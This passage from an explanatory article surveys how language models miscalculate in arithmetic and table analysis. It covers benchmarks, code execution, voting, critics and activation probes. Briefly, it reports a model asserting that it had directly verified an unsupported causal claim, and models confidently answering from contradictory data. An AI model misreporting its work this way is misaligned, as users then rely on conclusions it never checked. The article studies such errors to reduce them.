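and the two amounts add up to Omni's answer. If the savings go in at the start of each year, they earn interest for one more year and grow to $707,600.55. Adding the $348,610.83 then gives Grok's answer to the cent. Someone who saves every month does neither, so the question has no single correct answer unless it specifies when the deposits start to earn interest.

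The question about a puppy, which asks for the adult weight of a dog that weighs 3 kg at six weeks, has a similar problem. The calculator divides the weight by the age in weeks and multiplies by 52, which gives 26 kg, or 57.32 pounds. DeepSeek assumed that the puppy had reached about a quarter of its adult weight and answered 26.32 pounds. The question doesn't mention the breed, so DeepSeek's answer may well be poor, but the official answer's two decimal places imply more precision than the rule of thumb can provide.

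### Units

Unit errors account for 0.0% of the mistakes in ORCA, probably because of how Herambourg and colleagues sorted the errors. Their list of error types puts units and rounding in the same category, described as "mismatched conversion or precision". They put other mistakes that most people would call unit errors in different categories. Using a temperature in Celsius in a gas formula that requires kelvins counts as a wrong assumption, and treating a 5% annual interest rate as a monthly one counts as a wrong input.

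The five chatbots scored 60% to 83% on mathematics and unit conversions, but only 27% to 44% on physics. Units are hard to overlook when the conversion is the whole task. In a physics problem, the model has to detect without being prompted that a quantity is in the wrong unit before it uses the formula.

Tables can hide the same problem. If South recorded its delays in hours, as 0.5 and 0.4, while North used minutes, a model that averaged the five figures as they stand would get 57.9/5 = 11.58, which is in neither minutes nor hours. Labeling every cell with its unit would make the mismatch easier to see. The tables with mixed formats in RADAR include cases like this, such as the same weight written in several ways, and o4-mini handled mixed formats better than any other fault.

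Language models often make mistakes with time because it doesn't use base 10. The average recorded delay of 22.2 minutes is 22 minutes and 12 seconds, since 0.2 × 60 = 12. A model that reads the decimal as seconds would get 22 minutes and 2 or 20 seconds. It can make this mistake even after calculating the average correctly, when it converts the result to minutes and seconds.

### When rounding counts as an error

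Whether a rounded answer is wrong depends partly on the precision the user needs. In one ORCA question, chatbots had to calculate what $50,000 would be worth after 18 months at an annual rate of 5%, compounded weekly. Of the five chatbots, only Gemini and Grok matched the calculator exactly.

| Source | Answer | To the nearest $10 | To the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni's calculator | $53,892.27 | $53,890 | $53,900 |
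| DeepSeek V3.2 | $53,890.45 | $53,890 | $53,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $53,906.50 | $53,910 | $53,900 |
| ChatGPT-5 | $53,908.65 | $53,910 | $53,900 |

Herambourg and colleagues classify DeepSeek's mistake as a rounding error and the other two chatbots' mistakes as calculation errors. The largest error is only 0.03% of the balance, so all three answers are accurate enough for someone deciding whether to open the account, though not for a bank statement.

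Errors like these can arise when a model rounds too early. The weekly interest rate is 0.05/52, or about 0.0009615. If a model shortens it to 0.00096 and compounds it 78 times, the final balance is about $53,886, more than $6 too low. The model may still give the balance to two decimal places, but the cents are meaningless. Omni Calculator reports a similar case in which Grok 4 cut off digits while calculating VO2 max, a measure of fitness, and got 47.89 instead of 47.86. That difference would hardly matter to a runner, because a result from a single run is only an estimate.

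A mistake in the final rounding makes the last digit wrong, whatever the number is used for. When asked for a BMI, Gemini calculated 31.874 but wrote 31.8 instead of 31.9, the correct value to one decimal place. A user who needed only the nearest whole number would get 32 from either figure.

A small rounding error can matter when the value is close to a cut-off. If the delivery firm had to pay compensation whenever the average delay exceeded 22 minutes, rounding an average of 22.2 minutes to 22 would make it seem that no compensation was due.

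About a third of the errors in ORCA concern rounding or precision, so the exact-match rule has a large effect on the scores. The five chatbots were right 54.5% of the time on average. If all the rounding and precision errors counted as correct, the average would rise to about 70%, and Grok 4's score would rise from 62.8% to about 77%. These are upper limits, because some of the rounding errors would matter to a user. Even at its upper limit, Grok 4 would get almost a quarter of the answers wrong, although rounding and precision account for a larger share of its errors than of any other chatbot's.

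The three tests allow very different margins of error. Gu and colleagues accept a decimal answer in RADAR if it is within one unit of the last decimal place, Ravnik and colleagues allow a difference of up to 5% in FinSheet-Bench, and Herambourg and colleagues allow none after rounding in ORCA. Suppose a model averages the two depot averages and answers 23 minutes instead of 22.2. That is 3.6% too high, so it would be marked wrong in RADAR and ORCA but correct in FinSheet-Bench, even though the model used the wrong weights. Grok's 47.89 would also count as correct with a 5% tolerance.

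## Letting the model calculate with code

Code does arithmetic far more reliably than a language model does, so letting the model run code is an obvious way to fix wrong totals. But the model still has to set up the calculation, and most of the remaining errors come from that step.

### From the question to the program and back

The model first decides whether the question needs a program and, if so, writes one. A separate process then runs the program, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the program can do), and adds the output to the conversation. The model then writes its reply, copying the result from that output.

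For the delay table, saved as a file called delays.csv, the following Python program gives the right answer:

```
import pandas as pd

delays = pd.read_csv("delays.csv")
north = delays[delays["Depot"] == "North"]
print(north["Delay (minutes)"].mean())
```

The first line loads pandas, a widely used library for working with tables. The next two read the file and keep only the North rows. The last line prints 19.0, because pandas treats the empty March cell as missing and its average skips missing values. Now suppose that the model ends the program with this line instead:

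```
print(north["Delay (minutes)"].sum() / len(north))
```

This code computes the average as a sum divided by a count, but len(north) counts every row, including the one for March. The program therefore divides 57 by 4 and prints 14.25, without an error or a warning. A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, can go wrong in the same way, because SQL's built-in average skips blanks but its count of rows includes them.

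When a program crashes, the model receives the error message and can try again. In *ASTRA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by removing the repair step from their system for answering questions about complicated tables. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.7% with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and from 58.6% to 46.0% with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But the model can only repair a program that visibly fails, and the line that prints 14.25 runs without an error.

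How the data gets into the program also matters. The program above reads the file, so it can't skip April. If a user pastes the table into a chat window, the model may instead type 12, 18 and 27 into the code. It can then miscopy a value or leave one out, just as it can when it calculates without code.

The approach dates from 2022 and 2023, when researchers began to describe it as program-aided reasoning. Guo and colleagues cite *Program of Thoughts* by Wenhu Chen and colleagues, which describes the approach in its subtitle as "disentangling computation from reasoning". The model reasons by writing a program, which a computer then runs to do the calculation.

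### How much code helps

Code improves accuracy most clearly in long addition. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code was the only set-up whose accuracy didn't drop well below 100% as the numbers grew. It usually wrote a short Python script. Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly, so a run of nines doesn't make an error more likely.

Programs also have an advantage in counting. Guo and colleagues describe a question about how many of the 46 expense records in a table had an empty summary. The correct answer is 26. One method, which had the model inspect the table row by row in writing, gave 29 because the model reported blanks in rows that had a summary. Guo and colleagues' own system wrote a program to count the empty summaries and got 26.

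In a second case, the model had to calculate an average over 18 months, but the first four had no figure. With the row-by-row method, it correctly listed the 14 values to add, but got a sum of 47,596 instead of 51,596. The error is almost exactly 4,000, so the model apparently went wrong only in adding the thousands. The program skipped the four empty months and got the right average, 3,685.45. If it had counted them as zero, the average would have been about 2,866, which is further from the correct value than the answer without code.

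Both cases used DeepSeek-V3, and Guo and colleagues chose them to illustrate their system, which also rearranges the data table before passing it to the model. Their results on whole question sets are less one-sided. The results table compares the system's performance when it reads the rearranged data as text with its performance when it writes code.

| Question set | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| HiTab (statistical reports) | 82.2% | 89.3% |
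| AIT-QA (airline companies' accounts) | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| SSTQA (irregular spreadsheets) | 79.8% | 75.3% |

Code did best on HiTab, where many questions require calculation. It did worse than text on SSTQA, where the difficulty lies more in understanding the layout and the question. A program has to specify exactly where each value is. If it looks for expenses directly under a heading when there is another level in between, it fails or retrieves the wrong values. A model reading the text can often still identify what belongs together.

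Code also helps only if the model can write it. On SSTQA, Llama-3.1-8B was right 40.5% of the time with text and 10.5% with code.

*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), from the research company Mathematica, compared answers with and without code on a harder kind of data. Its 35 tasks were based on the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Some asked for population estimates and others for the effect of one thing on another. The estimates require weights because each person in the survey stands for a different number of people. If a 30-year-old stands for 150 people and a 70-year-old for 50, their average age is 50 without weights but 40 with them.

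In an article also called *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) reported that the models got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right when they used code. ChatGPT 5.1 got all the cause-and-effect tasks right, but not all the population estimates. Without code, the models' errors were often large enough to change a decision.

This comparison is weak evidence about arithmetic, because the models without code had no access to the survey data either. They could only recall or guess the answers, and Mathematica used that condition mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the training data. Even with code, the best model got about one descriptive task in twelve wrong, and poorly labeled variables made every model's results worse.

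### Skipped programs and miscopied results

Bie and colleagues identify two reasons why Gemini 2.5 Pro still got some long sums wrong when it could run code. Sometimes it calculated the sum itself instead of running code. At other times the program gave the right answer and the model copied it incorrectly.

If the model answers without running code, it can make all the errors of unaided calculation, and the user may not notice because the reply looks much the same either way. In Microsoft 365, GPT-5 gave two conflicting answers to the same equation, and the correct one came from a program.

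Copying a program's output is easier than adding, but a model with single-digit tokens still has to reproduce a 100-digit sum one token at a time. Copying errors should be rare for a short result such as 19.0. If the interface shows the program's output, a user can also find such an error by comparing the output with the number in the model's answer.

Some models start to write code but never finish. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models realistic office tasks and allowed each up to 20 rounds of running code. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran out of rounds on 37.8% of the questions it failed. A missing answer is less harmful than a wrong one because it is easier to notice.

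A reply can also contain figures that no program computed. Suppose the program prints 19 for North and 27 for South, and the model adds that delays at North are "30% shorter". That percentage is about right, but the model worked it out without code, so it is no more trustworthy than any other calculation done that way. It is unclear how often this happens.

A model can also draw an unsupported conclusion from correct calculations. Hex's *Introducing DataBench*, the data software company's undated account of its own test, describes how Claude Opus 5 examined whether orders shipped in several boxes led to more complaints. The model's counts were correct, but it then declared that each extra box was a separate cause of complaints and that it had verified this directly. In the company's invented data, however, orders were split when stock ran short, which causes delays and complaints by itself.

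### Code that runs but calculates the wrong thing

*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of such errors. It used 211 sets of questions about public data collected from government websites, in tables that average 210,000 rows. A model had to write Python code, and could revise it after an error message or an obviously faulty result. A set counted as correct only if every part was right.

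Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 39.3% of the sets correct, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 38.9% and GPT-5.1 with 34.8%. Most users would probably see higher scores, because Hasegawa and colleagues favored complex questions, over half the sets have several parts, and text answers had to match exactly. The researchers then sorted Gemini's wrong answers by cause.

| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
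|---|---|
| Missing filter condition | 32.4% |
| Faulty conversion of the data | 23.2% |
| Reuse of a wrong earlier answer | 8.7% |
| Faulty chart | 6.8% |
| Wrong table | 4.3% |
| Misunderstood documentation | 3.9% |

The largest group is conditions that the question implied but didn't state. For example, a population table may have separate rows for men, women and the total. If a program adds all three rows, it counts everyone twice. A "North total" row in the delay table would cause the same problem.

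Conversion errors occur when a program misreads the format of a value. A date such as 03/04/2026 may mean 3 April or 4 March, and pandas can choose the wrong one without a warning. Numbers with commas, such as "1,234,567", may load as text. Adding text values joins them, so "12" plus "18" gives "1218".

Such mistakes are easy to make because the model typically writes its program from a few rows of the table and has to guess what the others contain. When Hasegawa and colleagues increased the number of rows shown to Gemini from 10 to as many as 200, its score fell from 30.8% to 27.5%. A summary of each column raised it to 36.0%. The summary lists every category in a column, so it would reveal a "total" among the men and women.

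The choice of programming language mattered even more. On the 145 questions with text answers, Gemini got 54.5% right with Python and 24.1% with SQL. The SQL queries more often contained syntax errors or used the wrong column.

The choice of a single column can change an answer considerably. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, Rosidi (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra a table of 40 orders and asked for the average delivery time. The model's code subtracted the shipping date from the delivery date and gave 2.6 days. Counting from the order date gives 6.09 days, which Rosidi considers the only correct answer because a customer starts waiting at checkout. A warehouse manager might count from the shipping date instead. The code correctly calculated one reasonable definition of "delivery time", but the reply would have been much more useful if it had stated which definition it used.

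AIDABench tests a broader range of work with code, including answering questions, making charts and producing spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models, scoring 59.43% overall and 68.58% on questions alone. The tasks are demanding, since experts typically took one to two hours to prepare and check each answer.

Yang and colleagues label 67.1% of Claude's wrong answers to these questions as numerical calculation errors. Python's arithmetic can't account for most of these errors, so the label probably includes programs that used the wrong formula or the wrong rows. If so, it describes the wrong number in the answer rather than what caused it.

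### When the data can't support an answer

A program nearly always returns a result, even when the table lacks the information needed to answer the question. Suppose the delay table had a second row for North in February, with a delay of 28 minutes instead of 18. If only one of the two figures can be right, North's average is either 19 or 22.33 minutes, and the table doesn't show which. The program that correctly gave 19.0 before would now average all four values and print 21.25, which is wrong in either case.

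Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such problems in *TrustDABench*. They altered tasks from AIDABench and another collection so that the data no longer supported an answer to 1,205 of them, for instance by deleting a necessary column or adding a conflicting value. Eight models worked on these tasks with Python in a sandbox. A model earned a full point for declining to answer or asking for clarification for the right reason, and half a point for mentioning the problem but still giving an answer.

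The best model, GPT-5.5, earned 24.21% of the points. It answered without raising a valid objection in about two-thirds of the tasks, and the other models did so in about 80% to 96%. Half a point may be too little for a reply such as "February has two conflicting figures, and with the first one the average is 19", which many users would prefer to a refusal, but this affects few cases because most replies didn't mention the problem.

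Contradictory data was by far the hardest to detect. Across all the models, the score was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it was contradictory. A missing column often makes a program crash, which gives the model a reason to look again, but the program processes a contradictory row like any other.

Shi and colleagues examined cases in which models had raised no valid objection and found that 74.8% were confident answers with no hint of a problem. In some of the others, the model identified that something was missing but continued anyway. They attribute this to a tendency to keep following any calculation that runs. Prompts that warned the models about such faults helped, but scores remained low.

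The second half of the test contains 1,135 tasks in which the table looked different but the correct answer stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most stable of the eight models, but it still failed 9.10% of the tasks it had solved in their original form. The figure was 13.23% for GPT-5.5 and 36.99% for the small Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs, because the measure doesn't subtract the errors a model would make if it repeated the original task.

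For every model, adding rows explicitly marked as not being real observations did the most damage. In the delay table, such a row might be labeled "test entry". A program includes it unless the model writes a filter to exclude it. Reordering the rows did relatively little harm, as one would expect, because a program's average doesn't depend on their order. But when models read tables without code, the position of the relevant rows affected what they found.

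### Results from later in 2026

Newer models are better at this work but still inconsistent. In August 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave models 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, and each model used code to try every question five times (*Announcing AA-AnalystAgent*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 did best, answering 54% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. GPT-5.5 was right slightly more often on a single attempt (66% against 64%), but it answered only 50% of the questions correctly on all five.

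The gap was wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which answered 81% of the questions correctly at least once but only 41% correctly every time. Answers can vary even when a model uses code, because it writes a new program for each attempt and may choose a different column or interpret the question differently. Running the same program on the same data would nearly always give the same result.

Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model chose a wrong source or interpretation early and kept using it. An attempt could have several faults, so this wasn't necessarily the only cause of failure.

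GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, the *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, with a score of 62.5%, which means it answered 50 of the 80 questions correctly on all five attempts. That is about seven more than Claude Opus 5 solved in August. The best current model thus still gets more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts, although it can run as much code as it needs within the test.

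Evidence also suggests that models have become good at spotting some silent faults. Hex tested models from mid-2026 on 100 tasks in the invented company's database, using 32 combinations of model and effort setting. In one task, the company had renamed a sales channel without updating the old records, so sales from mobile phones seemed to collapse. In all but one of the combinations, the model found the renaming and corrected for it. If the delivery firm had started writing "North Hub" instead of "North" in March, a model this careful would probably notice that filtering only for "North" misses April's delay.

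The models did worse when an obvious answer was plausible but wrong. On average, they passed 75% of the tasks that asked a factual question and 54% of those designed as traps. There were only ten traps, and Hex sells software for this kind of analysis, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But Hex's explanation fits the other tests. When a program uses the wrong one of five columns that could all be called revenue, the output contains no sign of the mistake.

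### Which errors code removes

Code is very effective against calculation errors but helps little when the model chooses the wrong calculation. The table shows how well code addresses the errors from earlier sections, assuming that the model uses the tool and copies the result correctly.

| Error | With code |
|---|---|
| Shifted digits, wrong carries and wrong products | Removed |
| Skipping a row while adding or counting | Removed if the program reads the file, but not if the model types in the values |
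| Rounding too early | Mostly removed, unless the model types in a rounded value |
| Wrong row, column or filter | Remains |
| Blanks counted as zero, double-counted subtotals, mixed units | Remains unless the model allows for them in the program |
| Different answers to the same question | Remains when the model writes a different program |

Even when code doesn't prevent an error, it can make the error easier to find. An answer of 14.25 minutes doesn't show how the model treated March, and a model's own account of its arithmetic may not match what it did. But the program is an exact record of the calculation that produced the number. Anyone who can read the line with len(north) can see that it counts every North row, including the blank one. This helps only if the interface shows the program and the user reads and understands it.

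## Reducing errors without code: prompts, number formats, voting and checks

A model can't always run code, and a program doesn't help if the model picks the wrong row of a table. The alternatives are to change the prompt or the number format, combine several answers, or check an answer before the user relies on it. Most of the gains are modest, and some methods need access that users of commercial chatbots don't have.

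### Labeling every digit

Raju and Netrapalli attribute errors in long calculations to attention that strays to irrelevant tokens. If they are right, it should help to label each digit with its place, because attention then has more to go on than the digit itself. They tested this with a prompt that turns multiplication into a problem about polynomials, in which the power of x marks the place. The number 47 becomes 7 + 4x, and 86 becomes 6 + 8x. To multiply the two, the model writes out four steps:

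1. Label the digits: P0 = 7, P1 = 4, Q0 = 6, Q1 = 8.
2. Multiply every P by every Q, and add up the products whose labels have the same total: R0 = 7 × 6 = 42, R1 = 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80, R2 = 4 × 8 = 32.
3. Carry from right to left: 42 gives S0 = 2 and carries 4, 80 + 4 gives S1 = 4 and carries 8, and 32 + 8 gives S2 = 0 and carries 4, so S3 = 4.
4. Join the digits: 4042.

The column totals of 42, 80 and 32 are the same as in ordinary long multiplication. But to compute R1, the model can look for labels that add up to 1 instead of working out which digits in a string belong together.

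With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied 7869 by long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The figures below come from curves the researchers fitted to their results.

| Model and prompt | Length at which accuracy is about 60% | Accuracy at 12 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, ordinary prompt | 7 digits | 22% |
| Pro, ordinary prompt | 11 digits | 51% |
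| Flash, polynomial prompt | 16 digits | 89% |

The labels may not explain all of the improvement. The ordinary prompt told the model to multiply the longer number by each digit of the shorter one and then add the results. The polynomial prompt replaces that long addition with many short ones, and it twice tells the model to check carefully for missing or repeated digits. Raju and Netrapalli tried the polynomial prompt only on Flash. The prompt also makes the answer much longer. To multiply 7869 by an 18-digit number, the model has to write 65 labeled values before it can give the product.

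Writing out the steps seems to help with addition too. In their test of whether models switch methods, the researchers had the models pair up the digits, add each pair and pass on the carries in writing. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy was about 60% at 16 digits for both Flash and DeepSeek R1. With the written steps, it was about 60% at 24 digits for Flash and 32 digits for DeepSeek R1.

### Commas and position codes

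Earlier researchers addressed the same problem by changing how numbers are written. When a model groups digits in threes from the left, the place value of the first token depends on the number's length. In 2024 Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added much more accurately when commas grouped the digits from the right, as in 1,234,567. The first token in that example is 1, and the later groups line up with the thousands and units, as they do in every number written this way.

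OpenAI apparently didn't adopt this grouping, since GPT-5 still groups digits from the left, according to Bie and colleagues. Adding commas is easy to try, but it is unclear how much they help newer models. Singh and Strouse found that the grouping mattered less for larger models.

In the same year, McLeish and colleagues built digit position into the model itself by giving each digit an extra code for its place in the number. Small models trained on sums of up to 20 digits could then add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. A developer has to add this code before training. The polynomial prompt supplies similar information as text, which is slower but works with a model that is already trained.

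### Checklists

A prompt can also target mistakes in reading the question. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) took 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong and sorted the errors by hand into 21 types. The problems came from MATH, a collection that ranges from school mathematics to the first years of university. Faulty logic and misread problems were more common than wrong numerical calculations, which occurred in 61 problems. In 37, the model reached the right conclusion and then wrote a different final answer, as in the flower-planting problem.

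They then wrote a prompt with five questions for the model to consider at each step, including whether it has extracted all the conditions from the text and whether it has introduced assumptions that the problem doesn't state. They compared this checklist with three other prompts on 4,300 MATH problems. The table shows the average number of wrong answers over ten runs.

| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B |
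|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,111 | 692 | 2,058 |
| Ordinary, plus a request to pay attention | 1,105 | 596 | 2,068 |
| Two general questions | 1,102 | 474 | 2,067 |
| Five specific questions | 1,079 | 443 | 2,022 |

The checklist reduced wrong answers by 36% for Qwen3-32B, but by only 3% for Llama and 2% for Gemma. For those two models, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Simply asking the models to pay attention had no reliable effect.

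Qwen's large gain is hard to interpret. Two general questions produced most of it, so sorting the errors carefully mattered less for this model than for the others. Its scores with the ordinary prompt also varied a lot from run to run. Yoshida and colleagues didn't classify the errors that remained, so they can't say which kinds the checklist prevented.

One of the paper's examples shows the kind of mistake the checklist can catch. A friend has at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether they are packed in boxes of 12 or boxes of 13. With the ordinary prompt, Llama answered 157, which meets the box condition but is below 200. With the checklist, it gave the right answer, 313. A similar question might help a model average only the recorded delays at North. But none of the checklist's five questions concerns arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect fewer wrong carries.

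### Majority voting

Majority voting means sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five answers are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. Accuracy can rise further if the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer may then win with only two votes.

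When a wrong answer is the most likely one, the same arithmetic makes voting less accurate than a single run. Suppose a model counts the blank month as zero in 70% of its runs, and so gives North's average delay as 14.25 minutes instead of 19. A vote among five runs would then return 14.25 about 84% of the time, and the user would probably be more confident in it than in a single answer.

Voting also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time it answers a question. A misleading table layout can cause this, since every run starts from the same text and the model may misread it the same way each time.

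Voting may correct few errors in the best current models. It can correct an answer only when at least some of the runs are right, and in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to the same prompt.

Anyone can use voting by asking the same question in several new conversations, though each vote requires a full answer. The conversations have to be separate because a model's earlier replies in a conversation influence its later ones. If a program counts the votes, it has to treat "19", "19.0" and "19 minutes" as the same answer.

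### Filtering out misread tables

A vote gives the same weight to every answer, including those based on a misread table. Yang and colleagues tried to remove these answers with a critic, a model that checks another model's answer for a particular kind of error. Three open models answered each question eight times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the critic, looked for data referencing errors in every response, and the researchers kept the responses with the fewest. They didn't have the critic choose a single best response, because a model can cite a table correctly and still make a mistake in a later step.

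They focused on questions where at least one of the eight responses misread the table and at least one didn't, because filtering makes no difference when all eight misread it or none does. For Qwen3-8B on WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), this left 1,509 of the 4,344 questions. The table gives accuracy on these questions for four combinations of model and question set.

| Model and question set | Average of the eight answers | Filtering | Voting | Filtering, then voting |
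|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WTQ | 64.59% | 70.44% | 70.84% | 73.49% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 54.58% | 56.48% | 56.92% | 57.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 55.06% | 69.62% | 67.60% | 71.65% |
| Llama4-Scout, WTQ | 57.02% | 69.89% | 64.06% | 73.11% |

Filtering followed by voting did best in every case, which suggests that the two methods remove partly different errors. The gain was small on FinQA, a set of questions about company accounts. For Qwen3-8B on WTQ, it was 8.9 points counting only the questions where filtering could help, or about 3 points over the whole test.

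The critic had the correct answer to every question, which made misreadings much easier to find, so someone who doesn't already know the answers can't expect gains this large from filtering. Plain voting doesn't require the correct answers. Its 70.84% is therefore the only improved score for Qwen3-8B on WTQ that is a fair guide to what a user could achieve.

### A critic without the answers

To build a more realistic critic, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to find data referencing errors. They first trained it to imitate 2,000 of Claude's judgments, then had it judge another 5,712 passages and rewarded it whenever its verdict matched the label. The finished critic gets the table, the question and the passage, but not the correct answer.

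The researchers measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the critic's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real errors it finds. Training raised F1, which combines the two, from 69.5% to 78.2% on passages from three models and three question sets. A cheaper version, trained on errors the researchers had inserted, did well on familiar material but worse than the untrained model on FinQA and on responses from Llama4-Scout.

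The critic's F1 of 78.2% comes from a test in which half the passages contained an error, and its alarms would be less reliable where errors are rarer. If precision and recall were both 78% on that test, the critic would also have rejected 22% of the sound passages. If only one passage in ten contained an error in ordinary use, about 28% of its alarms would be right.

False alarms do little harm in rejection sampling because they only lead to another attempt. In this method, the model writes its chain of thought in pieces, and the critic checks each piece before the model continues. If the critic rejects a piece, the model writes it again, up to eight times. This stops a misread value before later steps use it. The next table shows accuracy on all the questions without a critic and with each of the two critics.

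| Model and question set | No critic | Trained 4B critic | Claude with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WTQ | 77.1% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.8% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama4-Scout, WTQ | 55.7% | 58.5% | 61.9% |

The small critic achieved 44% to 62% of the improvement that Claude achieved with the answers. On the hard WTQ questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63.88% to 66.37%, compared with 68.46% for Claude. It also lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's WTQ responses with a data referencing error from 14.04% to 10.08%, so it still missed most of these responses. Yang and colleagues didn't test the small critic with filtering or voting.

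A critic can therefore be useful even when it is smaller than the model it checks, probably because comparing a quoted value with a table is easier than answering the question. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three models, so it is unclear how much such a critic would help a current commercial model.

### Why a model accepts its own wrong sum

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues investigated why this can fail even when the model can do the sum (*The Validation Gap*, 2025). They gave four small open models short word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers, each with a worked solution. The model had to complete a statement saying whether the solution was valid.

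In some solutions the calculation was wrong but the conclusion was right, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others it was the other way round. The models detected these errors fairly well on the whole. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B judged 99% of the cases correctly, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B managed about 60%. (A case counted only if the model rejected the faulty solution and also accepted the same solution without the error.)

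The models did much worse when the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the conclusion, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12.39%, mostly because it called the faulty solutions valid. Yet all four models gave the right result every time when they had to complete the sums themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to parts of the attention mechanism that they call consistency heads. These heads give high weight to matching digits, so in effect they compare the number in the calculation with the number in the conclusion. If the two match, the model tends to accept the solution. To test this, they took a solution with the same wrong number in both places and replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a solution whose numbers conflicted. Qwen2.5-1.5B then detected the error far more often. Replacing the activations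 of six other heads didn't have this effect.

The models don't use their own arithmetic because the comparison takes place in the middle layers, before they have worked out that 5 + 8 is 13. A probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

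In the delay table example, a model might write "12 + 18 + 27 = 47" and then divide 47 by 3. Its working would be wrong but consistent, so a quick check that only compares numbers would accept 15.67 minutes. The check would be more likely to catch an error like the one in the flower-planting problem, where the last line contradicts the line above.

Writing out the sum again might avoid the problem, because the new result becomes part of the text, where every layer can use it. That would have a similar effect to copying activations from layer 22 to layer 1. This is also a reason to ask for a fresh calculation in a new conversation instead of asking "Is this correct?" Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test recalculation, and their models had to give a verdict immediately. Larger models and reasoning models may check their work differently.

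### Detecting errors from activations

If the correct sum is present in the later layers, a probe might find it even when the model writes something else. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They collected 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, half of which the model had got wrong, and read its activations at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the last few layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time.

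When the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most of the detectors the researchers built on this idea, or trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones, were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe for the correct sum had learned to add the two operands itself, which would mean it revealed nothing about what the model had worked out. Probes trained on layer 5 could read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct sum became readable only much later. They conclude that the probe isn't simply adding. They think it probably extracts partial, noisy information that the model fails to use fully, rather than a finished answer.

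The detectors also worked in a chain of thought. The researchers gave the model word problems from GSM8K that require only addition and had it write every step in a fixed form, such as <123+456=579>. Detectors trained on standalone sums were about 85% accurate on these steps without further training.

Correcting the errors was much harder. Whenever the best detector flagged a step, the researchers added a remark that the step looked suspicious and made the model redo it. Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. The model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps, or 11.8%, and left all 22 right ones unchanged. When told that the step was definitely wrong, it corrected only 16 and spoiled one right answer. A detector like this is therefore more useful for deciding which steps to send to a calculator or a person than for prompting the model to try again.

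### Replacing the wrong digit

Wen and colleagues changed the digit directly, without a second attempt. They used two probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B. One reads the last digit of the column sum, and the other estimates the carry potential, whose whole-number part is the carry. Together these determine the correct digit. If the model is about to write a different one, the software replaces it.

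In 123 + 392 + 136, the potential of 1.51 means a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit should be 6. If the model were about to write 5, the software would change it to 6, as long as both probes had read their values correctly.

The estimate of the potential is noisy, so the researchers allow a tolerance, usually 0.1 in either direction. In 130 + 251 + 121, the hundreds digits add up to 4 and the potential is 1.02. With the tolerance, it could be from 0.92 to 1.12, so a carry of 0 or 1 is plausible and the software accepts both 4 and 5. This avoids rejecting many correct digits, but it also lets through errors where wrong carries are most common.

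Wen and colleagues compared this with other ways of correcting sums of three ten-digit numbers.

| Method | Correct digits | Wrong digits fixed | Correct digits kept | Whole sums correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% | – | – | 28.1% |
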